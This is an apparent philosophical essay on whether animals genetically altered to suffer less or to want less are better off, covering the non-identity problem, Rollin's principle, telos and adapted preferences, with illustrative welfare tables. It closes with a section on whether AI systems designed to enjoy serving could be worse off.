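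*Creating human beings* distinguishes decisions about whether a specific individual will exist from decisions that determine which individual will exist. Comparing a life with non-existence suits the first kind much better. In the bulldog's case, the comparison shows that the dog is worth having, but it doesn't address why the breeder didn't produce the mongrel instead.

Under this approach, Rollin's principle would become a ban on creating any animal whose life falls below zero, with no comparison to the parent stock. Breeders could lower a line from +60 to +1 without breaking the rule, but they couldn't hatch either of the hens.

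### Harm without a comparison

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm a person even if it leaves her better off overall. In her example, a rich man shares his wealth with the people of an island by dropping gold from a plane, and a piece of it breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad of the gold on balance, but he can still reasonably complain about his broken arm. The case differs from that of a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while saving his life, because the rescuer was preventing something worse.

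Shiffrin infers that we may harm people without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but not simply to give them a benefit. Creating someone never spares them a greater harm, since they were in no danger before they existed. On this view, the bulldog's walks and meals don't justify giving her a struggle to breathe, just as the gold doesn't justify the broken arm.

But every life includes some pain, so the argument seems to count against creating anyone. Shiffrin accepts that having children is more morally hazardous than people usually suppose. This conclusion is surprising, and the argument's breadth also makes it hard to use for judging modifications. A farmer who hatches a thriving sighted hen also imposes some pain on her without consent, so the argument can't by itself explain what is special about hatching a blind one.

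Elizabeth Harman's account is easier to apply. As Palmer quotes it, causing someone "pain, physical or mental discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death" is enough to harm them. Harm is judged against the normal healthy state of the species, even if this individual could never have reached it. Harman also argues that the good things in a life may not excuse its harms if a different choice by the breeder would have produced another animal with similar goods but without similar harms. The mongrel would have enjoyed its walks too, so the bulldog's enjoyment doesn't justify her breathing problems.

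In the hen house, the sighted hen would have been spared blindness but suffered other harms that left her 20 points lower than the blind hen. Because the alternative is no better, Harman's reason for disregarding benefits doesn't make it wrong for the farmer to choose the blind hen, though her blindness still counts as a harm to her.

Palmer, following Ben Bradley, doubts that noncomparative harm makes sense when a life is worth living. This doubt seems right about a short life, which is a lack and can be short only by comparison with a longer one. But it seems wrong about pain, because a dog fighting for breath on a warm day is in a bad state, and we can see this without imagining another dog. The noncomparative account of harm is therefore convincing about the bulldog's breathing, but much less so about the two-year lifespan of the dogs bred for bored children. Blindness falls somewhere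 in between, depending on how much of its badness a blind hen feels.

Harman compares a being with the norm for its species, so a lack such as a short life can count as a harm even if no better life was open to that being. Palmer finds this strange, because whether a short-lived dog has been harmed would then depend partly on how long other dogs live. Dogs also have no single normal lifespan, since it varies with size and breed. And if short-lived dogs became popular enough, they would become the norm, and breeding them would no longer count as a harm.

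Judging an animal by a narrower norm, such as its breed's, can also miss poor welfare. *Flourishing dogs* (2016) discusses Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that an animal is entitled to flourish according to the norm for its species, and that for dogs the norm for the breed is relevant too. The paper defends an individualised idea of welfare instead. Someone might prefer this because a bulldog who breathes as badly as other bulldogs may meet her breed's norm and still be badly off.

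We could leave the idea of harm as it is and forbid anyone to create an animal whose welfare would fall below a set minimum. As Sandøe and colleagues mention, much animal-welfare legislation reflects the view that every animal in our care should reach a certain minimum. A minimum of zero would allow the bulldog and a minimum of +30 would not, but somebody would have to justify choosing 30. Both hens fall below both minimums, so neither minimum gives the farmer a reason to prefer the hen at −10 to the one at −30. If the rule applied only to modified animals, it would forbid the less miserable hen and permit the more miserable one.

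If harm does not require a comparison, complying with Rollin's principle does not rule out harm. A breeder who passes on the parents' painful condition in an equally severe form complies, because the offspring are no worse off than the parents, but still causes the offspring pain. The parent stock could at most be evidence of what a healthy animal of that kind is like, and modern bulldogs or broilers would be poor evidence.

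### Rights and the open future

Rights protect individuals even when harming them would do more good overall, so they are grounds for objecting to much of what happens on farms. But Sandøe and colleagues looked for an objection to breeding blind hens that wouldn't apply equally to breeding sighted hens for the same sheds, and didn't find one. The confinement and slaughter that violate a blind hen's rights would violate a sighted hen's too.

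The right to an open future looks more promising, because it concerns what a being will be able to do later. Joel Feinberg developed it for children who already exist. A young child can't yet choose a career or a religion, and parents violate the right if they settle such choices so early that the adult never gets to make them. Allen Buchanan and colleagues extended the discussion to parents who choose a child's genes. In an animal version, breeding a hen to be blind would close off a life of foraging by sight.

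A supposed right to a sighted future faces the same difficulty as harm, because that future was never open to this hen. If the breeder had respected the right, she would not have existed, and a different hen would have been able to see. Boonin, whom Palmer quotes on this point, says it is very unclear who would hold a possible right not to be "wrongfully conceived", especially when people respect it and nobody is conceived. He thinks such a right is arguably plausible only for lives that are wretched or not worth living. That might cover the blind hen at −10, but not the bulldog or the dogs with two-year lives.

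A better version of the objection compares creating a being to making a promise. Someone who makes a promise knowing that he can't keep it does wrong, even if the other person gains from it overall. A breeder who creates an animal with a claim that nobody can meet may do wrong in the same way. In *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Hurley and Weinberg defend a related idea about people. They argue that theories based on the claims each person has on others can explain how the victim in a non-identity case has been wronged, while theories concerned only with bringing about the best states of affairs can't.

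For animals, though, anyone who argues that breeding a blind hen creates a claim that nobody can meet must first show that a hen has a claim to see. A claim not to be in constant pain is much easier to defend, and it would apply to any hen in constant pain, whether or not she can see. A hen's claim to an open future is even harder to defend than a claim to see, because Feinberg's right protects choices that a child will one day make about how to live, and no hen will make choices of that sort.

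### Judging the breeder

Thompson tentatively suggested that people might dislike disenhancement because of the character of those who would do it. The project might show arrogance or cold greed even if no animal is worse off. This explanation avoids the non-identity problem, because the breeder has those motives whichever animal hatches.

Murphy and Kabasenche developed the idea most fully. They draw on the ethics of care, which gives moral weight to relationships and to responding to another's needs. A farmer with the virtue of care wants a real relationship with the animals, and would refuse to reduce what they can experience because that makes such a relationship less possible. Murphy and Kabasenche also suspect the industry's motives, since wanting to help animals only when it doesn't reduce production shows little concern for them. They don't demand pure altruism, but they ask whether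 a company shows the same concern elsewhere. This test is useful because anyone can apply it. A company that says it bred blind hens out of compassion should be able to point to something it has done for hens that cost it money.

Disenhancement has been compared with the lobotomies that surgeons performed on about 60,000 American patients between 1936 and 1956. Lobotomies also relieved distress by removing capacities, and they often suited the people in charge of the patients. The comparison is fair as a warning about motives but less fair as an argument about blind hens, because every lobotomy patient had a life before the operation and could be made worse off by it.

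In 2011, Palmer doubted that an appeal to character could show what is wrong with modification. If modifying animals with new technology is arrogant, ordinary selective breeding should be too, and it seems possible to pursue disenhancement humbly and out of compassion. Palmer's later article treats the appeal to character more favorably, using Thomas Hill's idea that a willingness to do something harmless can still reveal the absence of traits we admire. Parents who want a dog that will die at a set time may be unwilling to accept the long commitment that keeping a dog involves. But a defender could reply that the breeder examined a common feeling of unease and found no basis for it, which would be a strength of character.

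That reply exposes the main weakness of these accounts, which is that it is hard to show that breeding the short-lived dogs is callous without first showing that something about the dogs would bother a decent person. The accounts work better as a supplement. Once we know that a mongrel at +60 was available, we can say that a breeder who preferred the bulldog for her face cared too little about how dogs breathe. The verdict can also differ between two farmers who hatch identical hens, if one has already tried gentler strains and fewer birds per shed and the other has compared only feed prices. This may be a fair judgement of the farmers, but we learn nothing from it about how the hens are doing.

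On this approach, Rollin's principle would be a rough test of decency. Breeders fail it if they make their animals worse off for profit, but merely avoiding this shows very little decency.

### The verdicts compared

| Way of judging | Bulldog at +20, not a mongrel at +60 | Blind hen at −10, not a sighted hen at −30 | What becomes of Rollin's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative harm | No harm or benefit to her | No harm or benefit to her | Never applies to animals like these |
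| Different animals | 40 worse | 20 better | Compare with the animals that would have lived instead |
| Never existing | 20 better for her | 10 worse for her | Create no life below zero |
| Harm without comparison | A harm, with no good excuse | A harm, but the alternative is worse | Cause no pain or disease, whatever the parents had |
| Minimum level of zero | Passes | Fails | Meet the minimum, whatever the parents had |
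| The maker's character | Bad if looks came before breathing | Depends on what else the farmer tried | A weak test of decency |

The first row of the table follows the strict formula. Palmer would add the narrow exception that creating a life not worth living is a harm, so hatching the hen would be a harm but breeding the bulldog would not.

The two verdicts on the blind hen are compatible because hatching her is an improvement on hatching a sighted hen but a harm compared with leaving her place in the shed empty. The empty place adds nothing, good or bad. Hatching the blind hen is worse than that by 10, and hatching the sighted one is worse by 30. Someone who calls blind hens an improvement is usually assuming that the farmer will fill the shed, while someone who calls them an outrage may be thinking of the empty place. Both can be right about the comparison they have in mind. Which comparison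 should guide the farmer depends on whether the farmer can leave the shed empty, which is nearly always possible at some financial cost.

For the bulldog, the two rows that compare welfare scores conflict in the opposite direction, and comparing her with no dog at all doesn't resolve the conflict. Her life is better than no life but worse than the one the mongrel would have had. Her breeder can't defend the choice by pointing out that she enjoys her life, since the mongrel would have enjoyed its life more.

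Palmer finds none of the available explanations wholly satisfactory, though she thinks the impersonal ones are the best. She doesn't conclude that breeding unhealthy dogs is acceptable. Like Parfit, she thinks a gap in the theory is a reason to improve the theory rather than to breed sicker dogs. But she disagrees with his claim that philosophers should conceal the non-identity problem from people who might change policy because of it.

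### When the number of animals changes

So far, one animal has always replaced one other, and Q applies only to cases like that. A modification that changes costs or housing will usually also change the number of animals. Suppose a farm has 100 sighted hens, each with a life that scores −30. Blind hens peck one another less, so the owner can fit 400 of them into the same building, and each of their lives scores −10.

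| | 100 sighted hens | 400 blind hens |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each hen | −30 | −10 |
| Average | −30 | −10 |
| Total | −3,000 | −4,000 |

Average welfare has risen by 20 points, but total welfare has fallen by 1,000. Rollin's principle, which compares each animal's welfare with that of the parent stock, easily allows the change. So does Hare's idea if we apply it to "the farm's hens", since the hens that now live there are better off than the hens that would otherwise have lived there. But four times as many birds now have lives not worth living. If we compare each life with never existing, the farmer has harmed 400 hens by 10 points each, instead of 100 hens by 30 points each. If we set a minimum welfare level of zero, the number of violations has risen from 100 to 400.

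Average welfare is a poor guide here. If the farmer kept the 100 sighted hens and added the 400 blind ones in a second building, the average would rise from −30 to −14, even though the only change would be 400 more miserable lives. Adding suffering can't be an improvement just because it is milder than the suffering already there.

Comparing totals avoids this mistake but creates a problem for lives above zero. A hundred mongrels at +60 have a total of 6,000, and 400 bulldogs at +20 have a total of 8,000. If only the total matters, breeders should produce the bulldogs, provided there are homes for all of them. Parfit called the extreme version the Repugnant Conclusion, in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Palmer points out that applying this reasoning to animals would probably require breeding many more domesticated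 ones. It might even require managing wild places so that they hold fewer carnivores and more herbivores.

Some views give extra weight to those who are worst off, as Sandøe and colleagues note, and these may favour the larger flock after all. Suppose we square each hen's score, so that a life three times as bad counts nine times as much. The sighted flock's badness is then 100 × 900 = 90,000, and the blind flock's is 400 × 100 = 40,000. Squaring is arbitrary, but many people would rather that 400 birds had a fairly bad life than that 100 had a dreadful one. With this weighting, the blind flock would be as bad as the sighted one at 900 birds, rather than at 300 with a plain total.

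Whether the modification would raise or lower the number of hens is an empirical question. If the farm has to produce a fixed number of eggs and blind hens lay 12.7% more, as Ali found over two months, about 89 blind hens could replace 100 sighted ones. Total welfare would improve from −3,000 to −890, and the change would be an improvement on every method of counting. But if blind hens make eggs cheaper, people may buy more of them. Murphy and Kabasenche also expect disenhancement to make people less willing to give up meat, because they will believe that the animals suffer less. A company could therefore be right that each of its hens is better off than the hens it used to keep, and still be increasing the total suffering in its sheds.

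## Is a being better off if it is changed to need or want less?

In inventing welfare scores so far, we have assumed that we can tell how well a modified hen is doing. That is harder when the modification changes what she needs or wants, because getting those things is part of doing well. Rollin believed that removing needs could make an animal better off, and he based his argument on his idea of telos.

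Kramer and Meijboom quote a definition of an animal's telos as the set of needs and interests that are genetically based and "environmentally expressed", and that it matters to the animal to be able to fulfil. All living things have to feed, grow and reproduce, and telos, which Rollin called the "pigness of the pig", is how a particular kind of animal does so.

Because telos has a genetic basis, people can change it, as they did when they bred farm animals to be docile. Rollin had no objection to that in itself. Hauskeller, in *Telos*, quotes him as saying that telos "is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it". Rollin's example was a hen in a battery cage, who has a strong urge to nest but nowhere to do so. If scientists could remove the genes behind the urge, they might create a hen who was satisfied to lay her egg in the cage. Rollin preferred to change the cage,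 but he thought that if nobody was going to, the new hen would be better off than the old one.

This hen has lost the need to nest, whereas the hypothetical hens still have it and keep searching for a nest but no longer mind failing to find one. Kramer and Meijboom think this difference allows Rollin to oppose removing the bad feeling while supporting removal of the need. But his own definition makes the difference hard to maintain. If going without a nest no longer matters to a hen, it is unclear why nesting should still count as one of her needs.

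### Six needs out of ten

Suppose an ordinary animal has ten equally important needs, and its farm meets six of them. Engineers remove the other four needs and change nothing else. A better farm meets all ten needs of an ordinary animal.

| Invented animal | Needs | Needs met | Share met | Goods enjoyed | Needs unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the poor farm | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
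| Altered, on the poor farm | 6 | 6 | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary, on the better farm | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

If welfare is the share of needs met, the altered animal does as well as the animal on the better farm. If welfare is the number of goods enjoyed, the altered animal does no better than the ordinary animal on the same farm. Both results seem wrong. The altered animal has four fewer good things in its life than the animal on the better farm, but it avoids four frustrations that the ordinary animal suffers, which should count in its favor.

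A measure that counts both would be

welfare = needs met − *k* × needs unmet,

where *k* is how bad an unmet need is compared with how good a met one is. The three animals then score 6 − 4*k*, 6 and 10. For any *k* above zero, removing the needs is an improvement and the better farm is a larger one. If *k* is 1, the scores are 2, 6 and 10, so the alteration achieves half of what the better farm would.

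Kramer and Meijboom describe Rollin as measuring welfare by the extent to which an animal's needs are met, which sounds like the share. He would do better to use the combined measure, because the share stays at 100% even if nine of the thriving animal's ten satisfied needs are removed. A company could also raise the share on the poor farm to 80% by giving the animals ten new needs that the shed already meets. They would then have 16 of 20 needs met, but the four needs that were frustrated before would still be just as frustrated.

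Whether the combined measure supports Rollin depends on whether engineers can remove the four needs without making the other six harder to satisfy. Suppose removing an animal's urge to explore also means that it gets less from company, and it loses one of its six goods as a result. Its score would then be 5, which is higher than 6 − 4*k* only if *k* is more than a quarter. How much one need depends on another is an empirical question, and several of Rollin's critics have argued that needs are harder to separate than he supposed.

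### The tiger who doesn't mind

Hauskeller objects that Rollin took the word "telos" from Aristotle but kept little of its meaning. Rollin's telos is a list of the needs an animal actually has, which is useful for finding out what makes it suffer. Aristotle's telos is the kind of life an animal's body is organised for. A fish has fins because it swims, and swimming is good for it whether or not it enjoys swimming.

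Hauskeller contrasts Rollin's position with that of a British government-appointed committee that reported in 1995. The committee did not object in principle to genetic modification, but it rejected making pigs less sentient and responsive so that they would move less and gain weight faster. It called this an attack on the pigs' essential nature, though it apparently did not think the pigs would suffer. On Hauskeller's reading, Rollin would have to allow the same modification, and even require it, if it were the only realistic way to reduce the pigs' suffering.

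Kramer and Meijboom quote Hauskeller's example of a tiger in a small cage. It is sad to see the tiger there when he would rather roam, but perhaps sadder if he no longer minds. Hauskeller thinks this is because the tiger's body still shows what sort of life would be good for him. We react similarly to a person who is content with an empty life.

It is less clear why living the life its body is built for must be good for an animal. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which can include fighting rivals or going hungry to raise young. Hauskeller treats it as intuitive that the purpose an organism's parts exist to serve is good for the organism. Kramer and Meijboom doubt that many people now share this intuition.

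Hauskeller says that removing a few genes to get rid of one trait doesn't change an animal's telos, because the rest of its body is still organised for the old life. He doesn't say whether engineers could change the telos by redesigning the rest of the body too. Suppose they produced a soft, slow, clawless tiger that was suited in every detail to a small cage. No part of its body would be organised for life outside, so Hauskeller's explanation would give us less reason to pity it than a tiger that had lost only one trait. Yet most people who dislike the removal of one trait would dislike the complete redesign even more.

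A recent attempt to update Rollin's idea has a similar difficulty. Horses and People reports that a speaker named Wilkins proposed the "teleonome", the whole system of anatomy, physiology, behaviour and cognition through which a kind of animal survives and reproduces. Treating needs as parts of a system usefully corrects the idea that engineers can simply delete four of them. But a system can help an animal survive and reproduce without being pleasant for the animal.

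### Activities that are good in themselves

Kramer and Meijboom try to defend Hauskeller's conclusion without relying on his intuition. They take an animal's telos to be the good activities that are typical of its species and that its kind can do well. On their account, animals pursue these activities because the activities are good, and the body only determines which ones an animal can do well. A tiger too clumsy to catch anything would not be flourishing, even if somebody fed him.

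On this view, removing an urge that the farm will never satisfy makes the animal's life neither better nor worse. The animal misses the good of nesting either way, at first because it can't nest and later because it doesn't try. Disease resistance does improve its life on this view, because a healthy animal can do more. This view corresponds to the table's column for goods enjoyed, where the two animals on the poor farm are equal.

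Kramer and Meijboom don't claim that this is all there is to welfare. They agree with Rollin that, other things being equal, an animal with unmet needs is worse off than one without those needs. They also allow that people might sometimes be right to sacrifice telos for better feelings. These concessions bring their position close to the combined measure, and the remaining dispute is about how much weight to give an unmet need relative to a lost activity.

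Their account suits animals that have no unmodified counterpart, because it doesn't require a new animal to behave like its ancestors. An unusual animal can have a good life if it does a rich enough mix of good activities well. But somebody has to decide which activities are good. Kramer and Meijboom point out that people may not understand what is good about dust-bathing or rooting, and infer that we should presume against removing such behaviour. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't show that an animal without the behaviour is worse off.

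Other critics accept that the animal may be better off but object on different grounds. Gavrell Ortiz, in *Beyond Welfare* (2004), denies that reducing an animal's capacities always harms its welfare. She argues that respect for the animal's dignity gives us a reason not to block functions that are normal for its species, though other reasons can outweigh it. Michael Fox, whom Hauskeller also discusses, thought that an animal's telos should be inviolable. Rollin answered such objections by arguing that only individual animals have welfare, so a telos can become simpler without any animal being worse off.

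### Wants that fit the cage

People who can't have something often stop wanting it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adapted preferences. A servant who has learned to hope only for scraps may have no frustrated wants, but few people would say he is well off.

Milligan applies this thought to Rollin's view in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation* (2022). He uses Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state teaches children in their sleep to like the lives it has planned for them. Milligan accepts that a pragmatic approach to animals might permit the modifications Rollin had in mind, but he argues that they involve harms Rollin left out, even if the benefits sometimes outweigh them.

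Rollin himself considered the comparison with Huxley's *Brave New World*. He thought that people value reason and autonomy too highly to trade them for contentment, and that nothing comparable is at stake for a hen. If so, the analogy fails because the hen's case lacks what makes the novel disturbing. She has no considered view of how to live that removing her urge to nest would override.

Huxley's citizens have also lost love and serious art, among other things, and this seems bad for them even though they don't want those things. The hen has likewise lost nesting, but this is bad for her only if nesting is good for a hen who doesn't want it, as an objective list theory of welfare would have to claim. Milligan's analogy can make that claim more attractive, but someone who thinks welfare consists only in feelings or satisfied wants can still reject it.

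A hen from a line that never had the urge differs from Huxley's children in another way. The children would have grown up with other wants if nobody had taught them in their sleep. Without that line, this hen would not have existed, so no one has replaced wants she would otherwise have had.

### Two lives, two sets of wants

If we judge welfare only by wants, we need to decide whose wants to use. Suppose one hen wants a nest and lives in a free-range flock, while another has wants that suit a cage and lives in one. We could score both lives by the first hen's wants or by the second's.

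| Invented scores | Free-range life | Caged life |
|---|---|---|
| By the free-range hen's wants | 80 | 20 |
| By the caged hen's wants | 60 | 70 |

Each hen's wants favour her own life. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly for people whose choices will change what they want.

Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), imagines someone who will wish to be single if she marries and wish to be married if she stays single. He argues that, to choose prudently, you should judge each life by how you would feel about it while living it, and ignore how you would feel about it while living the other. For the hens, this means comparing 80 with 70, so the free-range life is better.

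Comparing the hens' satisfaction has the advantage of ignoring wishes that the caged hen doesn't have. But it assumes that we can measure both hens' satisfaction on one scale. A hen's choices can show that she prefers one thing to another, but not that her satisfaction of 70 is lower than another hen's 80. And if engineers raised the caged hen's satisfaction to 85, her life would count as the better one, however little it contained.

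In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values will change should decide by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. Including past values is reasonable for an adult. But a hen altered as an embryo has no earlier wants, and she has only one set of wants in whichever life she leads, so there is nothing to average and the comparison is still 80 against 70.

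We could instead average the two hens' wants. If the free-range hen's wants have weight *w* and the caged hen's 1 − *w*, the free-range life scores 60 + 20*w* and the caged life 70 − 50*w*. The free-range life scores higher whenever *w* is more than one-seventh, but no fact about either hen determines what *w* should be.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* (2006), Alex Voorhoeve considers another standpoint, that of people's preferences about which preferences to have. Someone might rather be ambitious and often disappointed than easily pleased. But these preferences can change too, and thorough enough conditioning could make its victims glad they were conditioned. Voorhoeve concludes that such changes undermine the idea that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. As far as anyone knows, hens have no preferences about their preferences, so we would have to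 use our own for them.

The problem is less serious when a modification only removes wants. In the example with ten needs, the altered animal's six wants are among the ordinary animal's ten, and both animals get exactly those six things. Judged by either animal's wants, the two lives contain the same satisfactions, but only the ordinary animal is frustrated. Rollin's argument is therefore stronger for an animal that has only lost an urge than for one that has acquired a liking for its cage.

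Improving the housing is even easier to defend, because the wants stay the same. An ordinary hen who moves from the cage to the free-range flock goes from 20 to 80 by her own wants. Hedonists avoid the difficulty in principle because they compare how lives feel rather than what anyone wants, but they still have to find out how each life feels.

### Pain that doesn't matter to the animal

In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), Shriver proposed removing the unpleasantness of pain. He distinguished the sensory side of pain, which includes its location and strength, from the affective side, which is how much it bothers the one who feels it. In people, the affective side can lessen while the sensory side remains. Surgeons have treated severe chronic pain by destroying a small part of the brain's cingulate cortex, and some patients reported afterwards that they still felt the pain but it bothered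 them less.

*Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement*, by Marcus Schultz-Bergin, describes the genetic evidence behind the proposal. Studies had linked the unpleasantness of pain to two enzymes (AC1 and AC8), a peptide (P311) and a gene (SCN9A). Mice bred without some of these seemed to feel pain without finding it unpleasant. SCN9A fits the list poorly because faults in it can leave people unable to feel pain at all, so disabling it might remove pain's warning of injury as well as its unpleasantness.

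When Schultz-Bergin wrote, nobody had tried this in any mammal except mice. Shriver relied on a scientist's opinion that at least some of these targets would work similarly in all mammals. Even if that is right, chickens aren't mammals. Developing the technique in farm animals would also involve many failed alterations, and Schultz-Bergin argues that any suffering this caused should count against the proposal.

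If a modification stopped a sow whose joints ache from standing in a crate from minding the pain, a hedonist would count it as a clear gain for her. But she would still be lame, which is bad for her if welfare includes healthy functioning. She might also still suffer from boredom or fear.

Shriver accepted that some kinds of learning may depend on finding pain unpleasant. He thought this mattered little for sows and veal calves in small crates, where they have few chances to hurt themselves. Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, reply that farmers keep most of their animals in large groups, where fights are common. Pain also makes an animal rest an injured joint so that it can heal. An animal that couldn't protect itself might need closer confinement, so the modification could make it harder to improve its housing later.

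### What bad feelings make possible

Monsó and Hintze's main argument concerns a more extreme modification. They imagine a pig called Wilbur, whom scientists altered as an embryo so that he never feels fear, boredom, anger, grief or anything else unpleasant. They specify that he was altered as an embryo so that the same pig could have lived unaltered, and they assume that he can still detect injuries and learn to avoid them.

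Monsó and Hintze suspect that Wilbur would also have fewer pleasures, so he may not be the hedonist's ideal pig that he seems. One reason is that a good feeling may depend on contrast with bad ones, though they admit this is uncertain because some psychologists think that good and bad feelings vary independently. Another involves "flow", the enjoyable absorption that people feel when a task is just hard enough for their skills. People get bored if the task is too easy and anxious if it's too hard. Monsó and Hintze speculate that an animal incapable of boredom or anxiety could not experience flow, because nothing would feel like a challenge.

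Monsó and Hintze put more weight on goods other than pleasure. If Wilbur, a pig, enjoys every pig's company and never misses anyone, his companions are interchangeable to him. He also can't reconcile with a friend, because he never gets angry. Shriver had welcomed the prospect of cows that feel no distress when farmers take their calves away. Monsó and Hintze reply that if a cow can't grieve the loss of her calf, her love for it lacks something essential and is perhaps no longer love.

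The best evidence they cite comes from rats. In one experiment, rats given an anti-anxiety drug were much less likely to free a trapped companion, but they still opened the same sort of container to get chocolate, so the drug had not just made them sluggish. Rats seem to help partly because another rat's distress upsets them. This makes it plausible that Wilbur would care less about other pigs, but the drug acted on adult rats that had grown up with ordinary feelings. A pig that had never felt distress might develop other reasons to help, such as enjoying the company of a pig it had freed.

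Wilbur would also lose some of his reasons to act, since boredom and discomfort prompt animals to explore. And he would stop protesting. Monsó and Hintze regard an animal's resistance to its treatment as a kind of political participation that is good in itself. This is the least convincing item on their list, because a pig can struggle without trying to influence how people treat him. But struggling still helps a pig if it makes his keeper stop, and Wilbur would not have that protection.

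These arguments don't carry over easily to milder modifications. A pig might need some fear and frustration to form friendships and learn skills, but he is unlikely to need months of joint pain. Monsó and Hintze chose the complete removal of bad feelings to make their case, and they mention research that has already produced animals that don't feel chronic pain. Such a modification could remove much suffering and leave intact nearly everything Monsó and Hintze value.

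### Who compares with what

Monsó and Hintze agree with Shriver that even Wilbur would be better off than pigs are on farms now. They say some such animals might go from a life not worth living to one worth living. But they object that Wilbur could never have a really good life, even if the farm improved. In the table of ten needs, they compare the altered animal with the one on the better farm, while Shriver compares it with the one on the poor farm.

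The philosopher Adam Henschke thought that the purpose of the project settles which comparison is relevant. As Schultz-Bergin reports his argument, we can't evaluate an action without knowing the reason for it. If Jack drives hundreds of kilometres to Chicago, visits his mother and buys some paperclips, only the visit explains the journey. Similarly, Henschke argued, reducing suffering doesn't explain disenhancement in the meat industry, because anyone who mainly wanted to reduce suffering would end industrial farming or spend the money on something like clean water. He thought the explanation is that companies want more profit and less criticism, and he concluded that disenhancement has no moral or practical justification.

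Schultz-Bergin replies that this may explain why a company pays for the research, but not why a particular scientist does it. An animal-welfare scientist might take the job because it is her best chance of reducing suffering. Her employer limits her options, which rules out ending industrial farming, but it doesn't determine her reasons. The company could have reduced criticism just as well by paying for more stimulating housing, so its motive doesn't explain why she works on disenhancement in particular.

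Schultz-Bergin is right about the scientist, but neither side's account of motives is relevant to the animal's welfare. If removing four frustrated needs makes a pig better off, it does so whether the company acted from greed or pity.

He also suggests why the arguments and the intuitions about disenhancement conflict. Most theories of animal ethics are about how to act in the world as it is, where altered animals would replace ones that suffer more. People who find disenhancement wrong may instead be comparing the altered animals with a just world that has no industrial farms. If so, they can consistently think disenhancement would be an improvement but a shameful way to achieve one. Schultz-Bergin adds that part of the unease may come from seeing animals treated purely as commodities, which disenhancement makes unusually obvious.

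### Zero welfare or none

An animal that felt nothing would have no frustrations, but it is doubtful that this would make it well off. In 2020, Shriver listed removing an animal's ability to feel among the modifications that might reduce suffering enough to offset harmful ones. But elsewhere he says that the headless, egg-laying "birds" would be neither enhanced nor disenhanced, because they would have no welfare.

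A being has zero welfare if the good and bad in its life balance exactly, as when a hen's pleasures just make up for her pains. A stone, by contrast, has no welfare at all. It doesn't suffer, but nobody would call it as well off as that hen. The measures used for the ten needs don't determine whether an insentient bird has zero welfare or none. If the bird has no needs, it looks perfect when judged by its unmet needs and terrible when judged by the goods it enjoys, and its share of needs met is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

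There is a good reason to say that insentient birds have no welfare level, rather than a level of zero. If they count as zero, adding 100 of them to 100 thriving hens at +60 halves the average welfare without making any hen's life worse. This result is absurd, and leaving the insentient birds out of the average avoids it.

A third answer could draw on Hauskeller's view that an animal's good doesn't depend on its experience. On this view, a bird that had wings and legs but never moved them might be doing very badly even if it felt nothing. But a creature that never had a head, wings or legs would be harder to pity on those grounds, for the same reason that the redesigned tiger is.

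The difference between zero welfare and no welfare also matters when we assess a change to an individual embryo. Suppose a technician alters an embryo that would have become a hen with a welfare of +60, and it grows into a living body that never feels anything. If the body has zero welfare, the technician has made the hen 60 points worse off. If it has no welfare level, we can't subtract to find the loss, and the change may be more like preventing the hen from existing. The right answer depends partly on what a hen is. If she is an organism, she exists and has missed a good life, but if she is essentially something that feels, she never came into existence.

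Shriver's two statements are compatible if we distinguish the amount of suffering in a shed from the birds' welfare. Replacing 100 hens at a welfare level of −30 with insentient birds would remove all the suffering from the shed, but so would leaving the shed empty. Neither would make any bird better off. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its insentient birds don't suffer, but not that they have better welfare than ordinary hens.

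In this respect the birds would resemble meat grown from cells, which seldom provokes the same moral objections. Schultz-Bergin, following Thompson, distinguishes building up animal products from cells from "dumbing down" a whole animal. If neither result can feel anything, they are equal in welfare because neither has any. But dumbing down is riskier because an altered bird starts as an embryo that would normally develop the means to suffer, so its makers have to be sure they removed enough. Cells in a vat are very unlikely to develop those means.

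## Is an AI system designed to enjoy serving worse off than one designed otherwise?

A breeder who wants hens that are content in cages has to start with ordinary hens and remove some of their urges, but engineers who wanted a contented artificial servant might be able to choose all its desires before it existed. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), argued that designing such a servant could be permissible. Most of the few philosophers who had discussed robot servants by then regarded them as a new form of slavery. In the debate that followed, philosophers soon faced the non-identity problem.

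This debate concerns what would follow if an AI system had moral status, meaning that it mattered morally for its own sake. Nobody has settled whether any system has moral status or ever will. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) notes that many people think current systems probably lack it. He leaves open the possibility that future systems could have it, because prominent theories attribute consciousness to kinds of information processing that computers might eventually perform.

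A system could have moral status without having welfare in every sense. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, explain that utilitarians base moral status on the capacity for pleasure and suffering, while philosophers in Kant's tradition base it on something like the capacity for autonomous choice. A system that could consciously choose but never felt pleasure or pain might have rights on the Kantian view, but a hedonist would say that it had no welfare and so could not be worse off than anything. The philosophers in this debate mostly imagine systems with feelings, wants and roughly human intelligence.

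### What the system could be compared with

An AI system has no species, so it has no species norm to fall short of. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, considers comparing it instead with the average achievement of persons with the same capacities. But the only such persons so far are human, and what they achieve depends on human wants and a human upbringing. If engineers later built millions of contented servants, the average would also move towards the servants' level of achievement.

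The purpose of the design could be another substitute for the missing counterpart. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built in every part for a three-day scientific dive into the Sun. Its makers gave it the desire to make the dive and immense pleasure in making it. Schwitzgebel and Garza feel some attraction to the idea that Sun Probe fulfils its telos by diving, but they don't want to say the same about a robot butler. Their reluctance makes sense, because if a system's good were whatever its makers built it for, any system that worked as intended would be doing well.

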